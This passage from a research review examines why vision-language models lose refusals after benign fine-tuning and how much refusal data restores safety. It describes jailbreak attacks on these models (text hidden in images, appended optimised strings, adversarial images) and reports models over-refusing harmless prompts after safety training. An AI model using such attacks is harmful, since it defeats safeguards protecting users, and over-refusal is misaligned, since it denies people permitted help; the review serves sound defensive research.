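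The two filtering experiments suggest that harmful samples are not the main cause, since large losses remained after cleaning. Both filters could have missed some harmful samples, but for these to be the main cause, the missed ones would have to account for most of the damage despite presumably being less blatant than the ones removed.

The fine-tuning loss naturally leads to a habit of compliance. Ordinary instruction data almost never has a refusal as its target answer, so nearly every example raises the probability that the model starts by answering. Nothing in the loss limits that change to harmless requests. This fits Zong and colleagues' XSTest results, where LLaVA answered more of both the safe and the unsafe prompts. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) also attributes weaker refusals to a "compliance bias", which its experiments reduced with refusal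 examples.

In text-only experiments, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Safety Offset Learning*) found that harmless examples can weaken refusals of harmful requests when they train a model to answer where it would previously have refused. Ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage. This could complicate the use of borderline prompts, which developers add to training data so that models stop refusing them.

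One result fits less well with the idea of a general habit of answering. In the Vicuna comparison by Lee and colleagues, refusals of harmless questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%, while the text ASR rose fivefold. Zong and colleagues found a much larger shift on the same harmless questions with what appears to be the same pair of models. The two groups detected refusals differently, which may explain the conflict.

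### Harmful images and their captions

The remaining explanation concerns the image itself. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a VLM caption each one. They then asked three VLMs to describe the harmful content, once from the picture and once from the caption, and also gave the captions to the VLMs' base language models.

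Training hardly changed how the models responded to the captions. Across the three models and seven subjects, the VLM's rate of safe responses to text was at most three percentage points below its base model's. Its rate for pictures was always below 6%. For example, Qwen-VL-Chat responded safely to 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures.

The caption results seem to contradict the text losses that Zong and Lee and their colleagues found, perhaps because the tasks were very different. Refusing to describe a caption about a cigarette is closer to over-refusal than to resisting a harmful request, and a model might keep one behaviour while losing the other. For the same reason, a low refusal rate on pictures of beer is not very dangerous. The results are useful because they show that content that triggers a refusal in words often doesn't trigger one as a picture.

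Xu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They found the layers where words of apology gained the most probability when a model refused a harmful text. Hiding the harmful words from the model at those layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers. At the same layers, the vectors for a picture and its caption were less alike than CLIP's scores for the pair suggested. Adding the caption's average vector to the image vectors at these layers made the models refuse many more of the harmful pictures.

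Adding the caption's vector restores refusals, which shows that the language model's old refusal behaviour can still be triggered. It doesn't show that a poor match between image and text vectors was the only thing blocking that behaviour, because the caption's vector carries the harmful content in the form the model learned to refuse. Adding it is therefore a little like adding the caption to the prompt.

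A training experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA's ordinary data but added a loss that pulled each picture's vectors towards those of its caption. Without any image refusal examples, the resulting model responded safely to 30.8% of the gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same base language model. Their method also looks up related text for each picture, some of it toxic, and adds it to the prompt. But the trained model was safer than LLaVA-1.5 even without this text, and LLaVA-1.5 gained little from it. The 30.8% is still well short of the base language model's 52.5% on gun captions.

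Models for other media may have similar problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless audio also weakens safety, and that the damage depends on the design of the audio encoder.

### Telling the explanations apart

Text-only prompts are the easiest way to separate the explanations, because image features cannot affect a prompt with no image. Something else must therefore have weakened refusals on these prompts in the two filtering experiments. Filtering had removed most of the harmful samples, so a habit of compliance is the best candidate.

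The explanations differ on whether text safety data should help with harmful images. If the model has a single habit of complying, training it to refuse harmful text should weaken that habit for both text and images. If image features fail to trigger refusals, this training should make little difference to images. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, text preference pairs lowered the text ASR by 24 points and the image ASR by only 5. Freezing the language model's middle layers, which earlier research had linked to refusals, reduced the text ASR from 58.6% to 41.3%, but the image ASR only from 97.3% to 91.5%.

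These results favour the image-feature explanation, but they could also arise if the model learned to answer whenever an image is present, since LLaVA's image examples nearly always come with helpful answers. In that case, even an irrelevant picture should make it more compliant. In the experiment described earlier, blank images had the opposite effect on borderline prompts, but the models were newer, and their developers may have trained them to be careful with images. Replacing a picture with its caption cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the features and removes the image at the same time. Testing the caption together with a blank image would distinguish them.

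Both causes most likely operate in the older models. A habit of complying weakens refusals in general, and harmful pictures trigger the remaining refusals poorly. All three comparisons with base models used VLMs from 2023 and 2024, most of which had no dedicated safety stage. Current developers often add one, which can hide or repair the earlier loss.

### Narrow harmful data in a later fine-tuning run

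Organisations often fine-tune a finished VLM for a particular job, and harmful samples can make up much more of the data at this stage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

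The average score on the image test rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 afterwards, but reached only 41.2 on unrelated text prompts. With a much smaller LoRA correction, at rank 8, the scores were 39.1 with images and 1.2 with text, so a text-only check would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Images may not fully explain the gap, because the two tests used different questions and the image test was closer to the training examples, which all contained images.

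These scores are not attack success rates, and they partly measure other faults. For example, one answer that scored 95 described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture. Gulati and Raval also report that a mix with only 10% harmful data raised the score to 39.1. The rank-8 model has exactly the same score and margin of error, which suggests a possible copying error, so the 10% result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

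Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Benign data can therefore undo some of the harmful behaviour a model has learned, although it can also weaken learned refusals. The safe examples came from BeaverTails-V, a dataset with safety labels, so they may differ from ordinary instruction data.

### Benign examples differ in their effects

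Recent experiments on text-only models suggest that some harmless examples weaken safety much more than others. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset of 939,343 examples. For each example, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on it would push a model's weights. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe answers, and trained small models on the rest.

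For Qwen 3 1.7B, the gradient filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.7% to 37% under an attack that appends an optimised string to the prompt. Removing the 20% of training examples whose content a language model judged least safe barely changed the ASR, which was 47.3%. Small Llama and Olmo models also benefited more from the gradient filter than from the content-based one, and general ability held up in most tests. An ASR of 37% is still high, so the filter did not make the models robust.

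The removed examples looked harmless, and more often included failed code runs, arithmetic word problems and simple programming tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, which would fit the habit explanation, but they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause. Short answers alone can't explain the result, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only about half of the major subsets.

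They also describe an earlier experiment by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in which the choice of examples mattered even more. Fine-tuning a text model on 100 benign examples selected for their similarity to harmful data raised its attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random benign examples. Average figures for "benign fine-tuning" can therefore be misleading, because two benign datasets of the same size can weaken refusals by very different amounts.

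The damage may also appear late in training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the text model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary instruction set. Throughout the run, the model's weights drifted in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fast, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. An early safety test could therefore look reassuring shortly before most of the refusals disappear. If VLMs behave the same way, developers would need to repeat the test throughout instruction tuning.

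## How many refusal examples are needed, and what they must contain

Adding refusal examples is the obvious remedy for a VLM that has learned to answer nearly everything. A developer has to decide how many to add, and whether each one needs a harmful picture, a harmful request and a good reason for declining. Much of the controlled evidence comes from VLGuard and from experiments that tested its components separately.

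### The VLGuard training set

Zong and colleagues chose 2,000 training images for VLGuard. Of these, 900 came from Privacy Alert, a set of Flickr photographs labeled as private or public, and 500 came from Hateful Memes. The rest showed harmful objects such as weapons and cigarettes (300), deceptive advertisements (200) and political memes (100).

GPT-4V classified each image as harmful or safe. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction about the image and a refusal that explained the problem. For a safe image, it wrote a harmless instruction with a helpful answer and a harmful instruction with a refusal. One safe photograph, for example, shows a woman watching a musician. The harmless instruction is a question about what her expression suggests, and the harmful one is a request for personal details about the people in the picture.

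GPT-4V judged 977 of the images harmful and 1,023 safe, though an appendix table swaps the two figures. Either way, every image has exactly one refusal, so the set contains 2,000 refusals and about 1,000 helpful answers.

The labels are noisy. One of the researchers checked 100 samples without seeing GPT-4V's labels and agreed with 81 of them. Of the 50 that GPT-4V had labeled harmful, the researcher considered 8 safe. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 150 of the refusals are for images a person would consider safe.

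### Post-hoc and mixed training

For post-hoc fine-tuning, Zong and colleagues combined VLGuard with 5,000 random examples from the model's original instruction data, which kept the model from becoming much too cautious. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B this way took less than an hour on two GPUs. For mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to LLaVA's full instruction set and repeated the original instruction tuning. The table shows the share of prompts that each version answered.

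| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VLGuard, harmful instruction with a safe image | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench with added phrase | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 26.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 91.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

Post-hoc and mixed training gave almost the same results with these refusals, even though examples with a refusal made up 29% of the post-hoc data and only 0.3% of the mixed data. Lee and colleagues' mixed training with LLaMA-2 Chat gave a similar result for images.

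The rate on FigStep dropped to 0% even though VLGuard contains no FigStep prompts. Many of VLGuard's memes and advertisements include written words, so the model was trained on some examples of refusing harmful text inside an image.

MiniGPT-v2 improved less. After mixed training, where VLGuard made up 0.1% of the data, it still answered 10.2% of the prompts with harmful images. That low share probably wasn't the reason, since the model answered 12.4% of them after post-hoc training.

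Stronger attacks still worked fairly often. When another language model repeatedly rewrote each request to find a version that would succeed, the attack worked on 62% of prompts against the original LLaVA, 34% against the post-hoc version and 20% against the mixed version. Images optimised against the post-hoc model's weights raised its share of toxic or otherwise abusive answers from 15.2% to 37.9%, close to the original model's 39.0% without any attack.

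### From 100 to 2,000 examples

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 VLGuard examples, always alongside the same number of ordinary ones. A small number of VLGuard examples made the model refuse plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and XSTest. Its resistance to AdvBench's added phrase kept improving with more examples, and it continued to answer most harmless XSTest questions.

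The plain requests were an easy test, because the original model already refused more than 93% of AdvBench without the phrase. All the tests were also text-only, so the experiment gives little guidance on how many examples a model needs before it refuses harmful images.

The privacy experiment described earlier helps estimate how many images are needed, because its training sample had only 500 VLGuard images, plus 5,000 ordinary examples. The test set had 69 harmful privacy images, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.2%. The model may have extended a general idea of harm to a new topic, or it may have become more likely to refuse in general.

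Training on preference pairs needed far more examples to have the same effect. *SPA-VL* (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. On AdvBench with the added phrase, the ASR was 99.6% after training on 100 pairs, 96.7% after 1,000, 40.0% after 5,000, 6.5% after 10,000 and 0% after 30,000.

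One likely reason is that a preference pair teaches the model which of two answers is better, and the better answer doesn't have to be a refusal. Smaller datasets also mean fewer weight updates unless training repeats the examples more often, so the curve may partly reflect the length of training. Zong and colleagues largely avoided this by keeping 5,000 ordinary examples in every run.

### Removing one property at a time

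Three features of VLGuard's examples seem useful. Safe images come with both a helpful answer and a refusal, harmful requests often come with a related harmful image, and refusals include an explanation. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, changed these features one at a time and retrained four LLaVA models with LoRA. Every run in the table except the first also included 5,000 ordinary examples. They identified refusals by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases.

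| Training data | MM-SafetyBench ASR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmless XSTest questions answered, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful XSTest questions refused, LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep ASR, LLaVA-NeXT with Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 96.4% | 92.0% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| Full VLGuard | 0.2% | 77.2% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Helpful answer and refusal in separate conversations | 0.2% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 0% |
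| No helpful answers from VLGuard | 0.2% | 76.8% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Random harmless images | 0.2% | 79.2% | 93.0% | 38.4% |
| One fixed refusal sentence | 0.1% | 70.8% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Generic reasons for refusing | 0.1% | 78.0% | 98.0% | 0% |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, every version of the data worked about as well as the original against typographic attacks, and the FigStep attack success rate was 0% in every row except the first. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Mistral-7B gave similar results. Leaving out the ordinary examples made all four models refuse many more harmless questions, so those examples mattered for helpfulness.

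The exception was the LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama-3-8B. When random harmless pictures replaced VLGuard's images, it still answered 38.4% of FigStep prompts. Its refusal rate on harmful XSTest questions was also no higher than before training (83.5%), yet it answered only 0.06% of MM-SafetyBench prompts. The paper gives no explanation. With only one run per condition, it is unclear whether this model needed relevant images or the run was unusual.

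Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that image content, paired answers and detailed reasons contribute little to safety, but their tests support a narrower conclusion. Full VLGuard already brought the ASR to almost zero on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, so these benchmarks could not show whether one version of the data was slightly better than another. Neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses a harmful picture paired with an innocent question, the behavior VLGuard's harmful images seem best suited to train. Testing the version with random images on VLGuard's own Unsafe subset, or on VLSBench, would have been more informative.

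### Refusing harmless medical questions

The same paper then tested refusal examples with no harmful content. The researchers took 2,000 questions about medical images from LLaVA-Med, a biomedical instruction dataset, and replaced each answer with the start of a standard refusal. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples, so refusals again made up 29% of the data. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

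| Test | Original | VLGuard | Medical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, ASR | 96.4% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| FigStep, ASR | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Harmful XSTest questions refused | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

If the model had only learned to refuse at random, at the rate in its training data, it would still have answered about 70% of the harmful prompts. It would also have lost many points on ScienceQA and VizWiz, but its scores on both barely changed. Wang, Guan and colleagues infer that LLaVA could already distinguish harmful prompts with images from harmless ones, and that its tendency to comply had kept it from refusing the harmful ones.

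The model's own explanations fit that reading. Training covered only the opening words of the refusal, so the model had to finish each answer itself. Given a picture of drugs and a written phrase about buying them, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused and added that such purchases were illegal and morally wrong, although no training example had contained a reason of this kind.

However, the model could also have learned to refuse the FigStep format. FigStep images share a layout and come with a standard typed request, so a model could score 0% by refusing every such prompt, whatever words the image contained. The experiment has no control with harmless text, such as a recipe, in the same layout. The medical questions also overlap with some of the test topics, since both benchmarks include requests for health advice.

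The model seems to have learned partly from the form of the refused questions. On MMInstruct, an ordinary instruction dataset, it declined 11.6% of requests, compared with 1.0% after VLGuard training and none before. Wang, Guan and colleagues suspect this is because LLaVA-Med contains many requests to describe an image. When they took the refused questions from LLaVA's own training set instead, accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about 15%, and the attacks succeeded more often than with the medical refusals.

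The medical refusals also helped little on text. They raised the refusal rate on harmful XSTest questions by 6.5 points, compared with 21 for VLGuard. For LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral-7B, the gains were 7 and 31 points. The medical refusals should have helped more if a general habit of complying were the whole problem. But their examples all contained images, so the model may have learned to refuse only when the prompt includes one.

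The ASR figures for MM-SafetyBench also need careful interpretation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B without safety training, *SPA-VL* reports an average of 20.5%, while Wang, Guan and colleagues report 96.4%. Wang, Guan and colleagues used phrase matching, which counted answers about finance and health as successful attacks even though Llama Guard 3 often classified them as safe. Their fall from 96.4% to 5.6% therefore shows a large change in how often the model refuses, and a smaller change in how much harmful content it produces.

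### Relevance and quantity

The medical refusals did not work when they made up a small part of a large dataset. Wang, Guan and colleagues repeated LLaVA's full instruction tuning with refusals equal to 2% and 5% of the original data. Even 2% came to about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as in the successful post-hoc run. The table compares these results with those of Zong and colleagues, all for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

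| Refusal data | Training | Share of data | FigStep ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, 2,000 refusals | Post-hoc | 29% | 0% |
| VLGuard, 2,000 refusals | Full instruction tuning | 0.3% | 0% |
| Medical, 2,000 refusals | Post-hoc | 29% | 0.2% |
| Medical, about 13,000 refusals | Full instruction tuning | 2% | 99.4% |
| Medical, about 33,000 refusals | Full instruction tuning | 5% | 99.8% |

At these lower shares, the medical refusals cut the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 96.4% to 58.9% with 2% refusals and to 60.1% with 5%, so more than doubling the number of refusals brought no further gain. In a series of post-hoc runs, reducing the ASR again took a larger share of refusals on FigStep than on MM-SafetyBench, and 29% was enough for both.

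Relevant refusals worked at 0.3% of the mix, while content-free ones failed at 5%. These results come from separate studies, which may have differed in details such as the refusal phrases used to judge responses. For example, the studies measured FigStep ASRs of 90.4% and 100% for the original model. That difference is much smaller than the one between 0% and 99.8%.

The length of VLGuard's refusals doesn't explain the result either. They are much longer than the standard refusal, which could have given each one more weight in training, but they contain fewer words in total. VLGuard's 2,000 refusals contain roughly 136,000 words, based on the average lengths that Zong and colleagues report, while 33,000 copies of the nine-word standard refusal contain about 300,000.

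A more plausible explanation is that harmful requests share a feature that the language model already represents. Training can link refusal to that feature without making the model less likely to answer other requests, so the ordinary data does not counteract the change. Medical questions have no such feature, so in a mix that is 95% helpful answers, the model can fit the refusals most easily by learning to decline questions about medical scans, which does not help against FigStep. When refusals make up 29% of a short run, they also make the model more likely to refuse in general, and harmful prompts are probably the first it starts to refuse. Neither study tested this directly. A single study that put 2,000 VLGuard refusals and 2,000 medical refusals into the same full mix would answer much of the question.

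### Small doses in newer models

Current VLMs usually start with more safety training than LLaVA had, and the 2024 recipe can make them refuse too many harmless prompts. *SafeGRPO* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on VLGuard. The model's average safety score on FigStep rose from 84.4 to 97.3 out of 100. But it also refused 95% of the harmless prompts in MOSSBench, up from 21%, and its ScienceQA accuracy fell from 91.9% to 5.6%. The paper attributes the lost accuracy to overfitting and to answers that no longer followed the required format.

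The training settings probably contributed. Zong and colleagues added ordinary examples to VLGuard, but the paper does not mention doing this. It also used batches of 8 examples instead of 128. Three passes over VLGuard at that batch size make at least 750 weight updates, compared with fewer than 200 in the original post-hoc run, so the same 2,000 refusals can have a much stronger effect on the model.

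At the other extreme, Shayegani and colleagues noticeably changed Qwen3-VL-8B's behavior with 20 refusals, which made up 0.8% of the training data. The rest was 1,000 answers to harmless questions and their usual object-locating examples. The model's refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 86.5% on harmful VLSU questions and from 45.7% to 63.4% on requests to cause harm around a robot, although no training example came from the robot test. Its refusal rate on questions that invite stereotypes stayed at about 88%. All 20 training refusals concerned direct harm, so this is another hint that the content of the refusals matters.

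Over-refusal on MOSSBench also rose, from 15.3% to 27.3%. This increase was larger than the one on harmful VLSU questions, so part of the effect was probably a general shift towards refusing. With 120 refusals, the model declined 92.9% of the VLSU questions and 79.9% of the robot requests, while over-refusal was slightly lower at 24.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of refusals, because the extra 100 were responses to requests to mark something in a picture, and the larger mix also had more harmless examples of such requests.

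Two other runs varied the subject of the refusals. Training on 70 refusals of directly harmful requests raised refusals on the robot test to 89.0%, more than training on the full 120 did. Training on 50 refusals of stereotype questions raised them only to 53.0%. The stereotype run had fewer refusals, and all of them answered requests to mark a person, so subject was not the only difference. Still, VLGuard's success on its missing privacy category is not enough reason to expect any kind of refusal to cover every kind of harm.

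Some recent training data contains no refusals. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, generated 700 threatening pictures, with features such as warning signs and surveillance cameras, and trained VLMs on 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them. They report a lower ASR on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and other models, with less over-refusal. They believe that repeated exposure to threatening scenes makes a model more vigilant. GPT-4o-mini, which has had safety training, wrote the answers, so the VLMs may also have picked up some caution from its wording. If the result holds up, refusals are not the only way to trigger safe behaviour that a model already has.

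Tests on text-only models also suggest that few examples are needed, at least when the model previously refused harmful requests. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) fine-tuned models on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples, which weakened their refusals. Further training on a single safety example restored safety to its earlier level. More examples added little safety and noticeably reduced performance on the task. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that 50 examples of reasoning about safety were enough to give a reasoning model a low ASR without reducing its accuracy.

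Where researchers have measured safety across a range of training set sizes, the gains level off early. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. These figures may not apply to images, because a text model can build on refusals it already learned from text, while a VLM may never have learned to refuse a harmful image.

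Even within text, a small set of safety examples works best when it resembles the rest of the fine-tuning data. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned text models on 10,000 list-style instructions. Safety examples in other styles reduced the ASR, but only list-style examples fully preserved the models' safety, and 50 were enough.

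## Whether safety data transfers between text, images and output formats

Text-only safety data is easy to get because large collections of harmful prompts with safe answers already exist for language models. If training on them also made a VLM refuse harmful images, developers would not need to collect such images. Two 2024 studies, both using LLaVA-1.5-7B, reached opposite conclusions about whether this works.

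Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only refusal dataset, Safety LLaMA, and kept the 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each version answered.

| Test | Original | Text-only refusals | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench with added phrase | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| VLGuard, harmful instruction with a safe image | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
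| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0% |

Training on text-only refusals worked at least as well as training on VLGuard for text prompts, but hardly at all on FigStep. More surprisingly, the model still answered 85.1% of harmful instructions paired with safe images, even though the harm is in the typed instruction, where text-only training should help most. VLGuard had an advantage on its own test set, and some of that set's instructions, such as requests for personal details, are milder than AdvBench's. Even so, the model seems to have learned to refuse only in conversations without a picture.

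Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used text-only unlearning instead and found that it transferred well. On Jailbreak in Pieces, in which the typed request refers to objects that only the image shows, the ASR fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, with Llama Guard as the judge. On the small version of JailbreakV, it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, put the FigStep ASR at 53.8% before training and 5.7% afterwards, though each rater read only 252 answers across all the models and tests.

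The text-only training took 2.2 hours on one GPU, compared with roughly 14 hours for training on images. Much of the difference probably comes from shorter prompts, since each image adds 576 vectors to LLaVA-1.5's input.

### The three terms of textual unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs harmful prompts $x_h$, each with a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$, and harmless prompts $x_b$. With the weights they used, the loss is

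$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) \;+\; \ell(x_h, y_r) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_b)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_b)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of an answer, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. Because of the minus sign, lowering the total makes the harmful answer less likely. The middle term is ordinary refusal training. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from the original ones, and it is zero if they have not moved.

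The unlearning term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by another 3.5, although the model would already hardly ever have given that answer. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the changes have stopped being useful.

This may be why the unlearned model of Hu and colleagues collapsed into repetition and scored 0 on MM-Vet. They updated all the weights of the language model, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues trained only a LoRA correction, which probably limited the damage. Hu and colleagues also tried a variant whose unlearning term levels off once the harmful answer has become much less likely than it was originally. That model scored 26.7 on MM-Vet, slightly below the original LLaVA's 29.8.

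In Chakraborty and colleagues' own experiment, text-only unlearning also lowered the scores of the model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The scores came from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The average fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on the test questions and from 0.46 to 0.35 on the training questions, even though the last term of the loss was meant to preserve the model's behaviour on the training questions. Two of the three versions trained on images scored even lower, at 0.27 and 0.25, so the drop is not specific to text-only training. With LLaVA-1.6, text-only unlearning lowered the average only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.20.

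Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but Chakraborty and colleagues reported no test of over-refusal. A model that refused every request to explain how to make the objects in a picture, even harmless ones such as paper boats, could still do well on all their measures.

### Why the two results can both hold

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that unlearning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning because it only has to move the model away from harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning forces it towards one fixed answer, which encourages memorising. They do not report a model fine-tuned on refusals from the same text, which would have tested this. Hu and colleagues trained such a model, and it responded safely to 96.4% of FigStep, compared with 99.8% for the unlearned model. The training objective alone therefore can't explain why training on text-only refusals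 failed on FigStep in Zong and colleagues' experiments.

The training data also differed in the range of harms it covered. The text-only unlearning used PKU-SafeRLHF, a broad collection of harmful questions and answers, while the weakest image-trained models in the comparison were trained only on FigStep. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that covering more kinds of harm matters more than including images. Their results support this for the datasets they compared, but those datasets differed both in the range of harms they covered and in whether they included images.

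The ordinary examples may also matter. Zong and colleagues mixed their text-only refusals with LLaVA data, which may have taught the model to answer whenever a prompt includes a picture. The text-only runs by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues included no pictures, so they could not have taught this habit. None of these teams tested the explanation directly. Testing it would take one more run that combines Zong and colleagues' text-only refusals with text-only ordinary examples.

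In some tests, the text alone reveals the harm, so a model can pass without using the image. For example, one prompt in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper asks how to plant the objects in a picture on a plane without being detected, and the intent is clear whatever the picture shows. But another asks only what the objects in the picture are and how to make them, and the model refused that too after unlearning.

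The wording of such prompts may explain how text-only training helped. In one printed answer, the unlearned model first identifies the objects as drug pipes and then declines to say more. Naming them puts the harmful content in the model's own text, where text-only training can take effect. If so, this training would help less with prompts that don't lead the model to describe the picture.

### Text-only and image training on VLSBench

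VLSBench is a harder test of transfer because its questions do not reveal the harm in the images. For the supervised comparison, Hu and colleagues built a text-only dataset the same size as VLGuard, using 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from a SafeRLHF dataset, with safe answers to the harmful prompts written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also trained LLaVA on 30,000 preference pairs from SPA-VL, with and without the images. The table gives the share of VLSBench prompts that each model answered safely, as judged by GPT-4o.

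| Model | Training method | Before | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference pairs | 6.6% | 14.0% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with images gave better results in every row. The preference-pair row is the most direct comparison because both versions used the same questions and answers, while the supervised runs also differed in who wrote the answers and which harms they covered. But without its images, SPA-VL has many questions about pictures the model can't see, so text written to stand alone might have done better.

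The Qwen2-VL results considerably weaken the case for training with images. Text-only training raised the model's rate of safe responses by 54 points, more than four-fifths of the gain from training with images. For the LLaVA models, the share was between a third and a half. Qwen2-VL may connect images and text better, which would help it apply what it learns from text to images. But this is only one model, and most of its safe answers were warnings rather than refusals (56 of the 67 points for the text-only version). VLSBench has no harmless prompts, so a model that added warnings to every answer would also score well.

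Text-only training also reduced Qwen2-VL's general ability less than training on VLGuard did. Its MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 46.5 after text-only training and to 30.3 after training on VLGuard.

On other tests, whether text-only training or training with images works better depends on how closely the training examples resemble the attack. LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 93.2% of the jailbreak prompts in JailbreakV after text-only fine-tuning, compared with 66.1% after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Most of those jailbreaks were originally written for text models. On MM-SafetyBench, training with images worked better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to wording, since many of the benchmark's prompts use phrases such as "the image shows", which never occur in the text-only data.

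One experiment suggests that better transfer of safety training from text to images would not be enough to make VLMs safe on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 200 of its prompts with written captions and gave the prompts to language models. Qwen2.5-7B responded safely to 22.0% of them and Llama-3.1-8B to 33.5%. Some captions may have left out the dangerous detail. If they did not, even a VLM that treated pictures exactly as its base language model treats text would fail on most of these prompts, because the base model does not recognise the danger when it reads the caption and the text together.

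### From images to text

Safety learned with images seems to carry over to text more easily than the reverse. VLGuard made LLaVA far more resistant to AdvBench with the added phrase, even though all of its examples contain images. The examples also contain typed instructions, so the model trains on both kinds of input at once. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports a similar result for guard models, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Its largest guard had no text-only training examples, yet averaged an F1 score of 83.7% on four text-only tasks, 1.2 points above the best guard built for text. However, recognising harmful text transfers more easily than refusing it, and the underlying Qwen3-VL model was already quite capable with text.

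Safety data in one format does not automatically improve safety in another. Lee and colleagues added VLGuard, an image-and-text safety dataset, to the data used to adapt LLaMA-2 Chat into a vision-language model, but this restored little of the model's text safety. Training on medical refusal examples with images also barely improved safety on harmful text questions.

The imbalance is sharper in Omni-Mol, a chemistry model that can receive a molecule as text alone or together with a graph of its structure. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on harmful and harmless requests in one or both of these forms, then measured how often it attempted harmful requests about hazardous molecules.

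| Training | Harmful requests attempted, text only | Harmful requests attempted, with graph | Harmless tasks refused, text only | Harmless tasks refused, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Text only | 13% | 94% | 4.1% | 0% |
| With graphs | 1% | 5% | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| Both | 0% | 2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

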